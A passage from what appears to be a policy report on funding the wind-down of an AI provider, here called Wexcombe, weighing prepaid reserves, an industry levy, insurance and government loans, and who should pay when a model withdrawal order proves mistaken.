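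The reserve should cover the full cost of running the service, not just the part that customers' payments don't cover, because customers may pay late or dispute their bills while cloud companies expect immediate payment. Even so, keeping the service running is affordable if it is limited to critical users, but not if it includes everyone. The number of critical users can fall as they move to other services, though the cost will fall more slowly because the model needs a minimum number of machines to run.

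### Where the money could come from

A prepaid fund is the only source of money certain to be available when a provider fails, as long as creditors can't reach it. In the United States, owners of nuclear power stations already have to set money aside to dismantle their reactors. If Wexcombe's investors expect a return of 15 per cent and the fund earns 4, keeping $64.8 million in it costs the company about $7.1 million a year, or half of 1 per cent of its computing bill. A fund covering all customers would cost $79 million a year.

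The company has to pay into a wind-down fund while it's healthy, because it will have no money to spare once it is failing. The amount also needs checking whenever the list of critical uses grows.

**An industry levy** would need less money in total than separate reserves. If six providers each held $64.8 million, they would lock up $389 million, although they probably wouldn't all fail together. A shared fund big enough for two failures would hold $130 million. Collecting the money after a failure, as Ofgem did from British energy customers, would take $13 million from each of the five survivors. But careful companies would be paying for careless ones, and if an investment crash caused the failure, the survivors might be short of money too. ARI already proposes that developers pay their examination fees through a fund run by the regulator. That fund is meant for audits, but it could also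 collect a levy.

**Insurance** would cost much more than the average claim, which is about $1.3 million a year on a $64.8 million policy if the chance of failure is 2 per cent a year. The premium would be higher because an insurer would have only a handful of customers and almost no past failures to learn from. The insurer might also refuse to cover a wind-down ordered by the government, or dispute the claim for a month while the cloud companies wait. Unlike the other sources, insurance could alert the regulator to trouble, since a tripled premium would show that somebody with money at stake had become worried. That partly makes up for the missing market price in Mehta's list. But the premium would mostly reflect the risk of financial failure, because an insurer that pays only for the wind-down has little reason to consider the harm a dangerous model does to other people.

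**Public money** can arrive quickly and in any amount, so companies might come to rely on it. A government can limit that by funding the service rather than rescuing the company. It would lend $64.8 million to keep the critical uses running, let the shareholders lose everything, and be repaid first when the assets are sold. Voters may still object to supporting users abroad. If 50 of the 140 critical uses are in other countries, and all 140 need similar amounts of computing, about $23 million of the loan would go to foreign users such as hospitals.

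The most practical way to pay for a wind-down is probably a prepaid fund for the first 90 days, a shared levy for the next 90, and a government loan only if both run out. A small provider could buy a bank guarantee instead of locking up its cash.

A forced withdrawal needs less outside money if the provider is still solvent and still earns money from its older model. It is harder to decide who should pay when the order turns out to be a mistake. If Wexcombe lost all its income for 18 days, the time Fable 5 was off, it would lose $54 million, and its customers would also have to pay typists. A provider whose model really was dangerous should bear these costs itself, as a carmaker does in a recall. If a court later finds that the government lacked the evidence, the government should pay at least part of them. Otherwise the official who signs the order has little financial reason to check it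 first.
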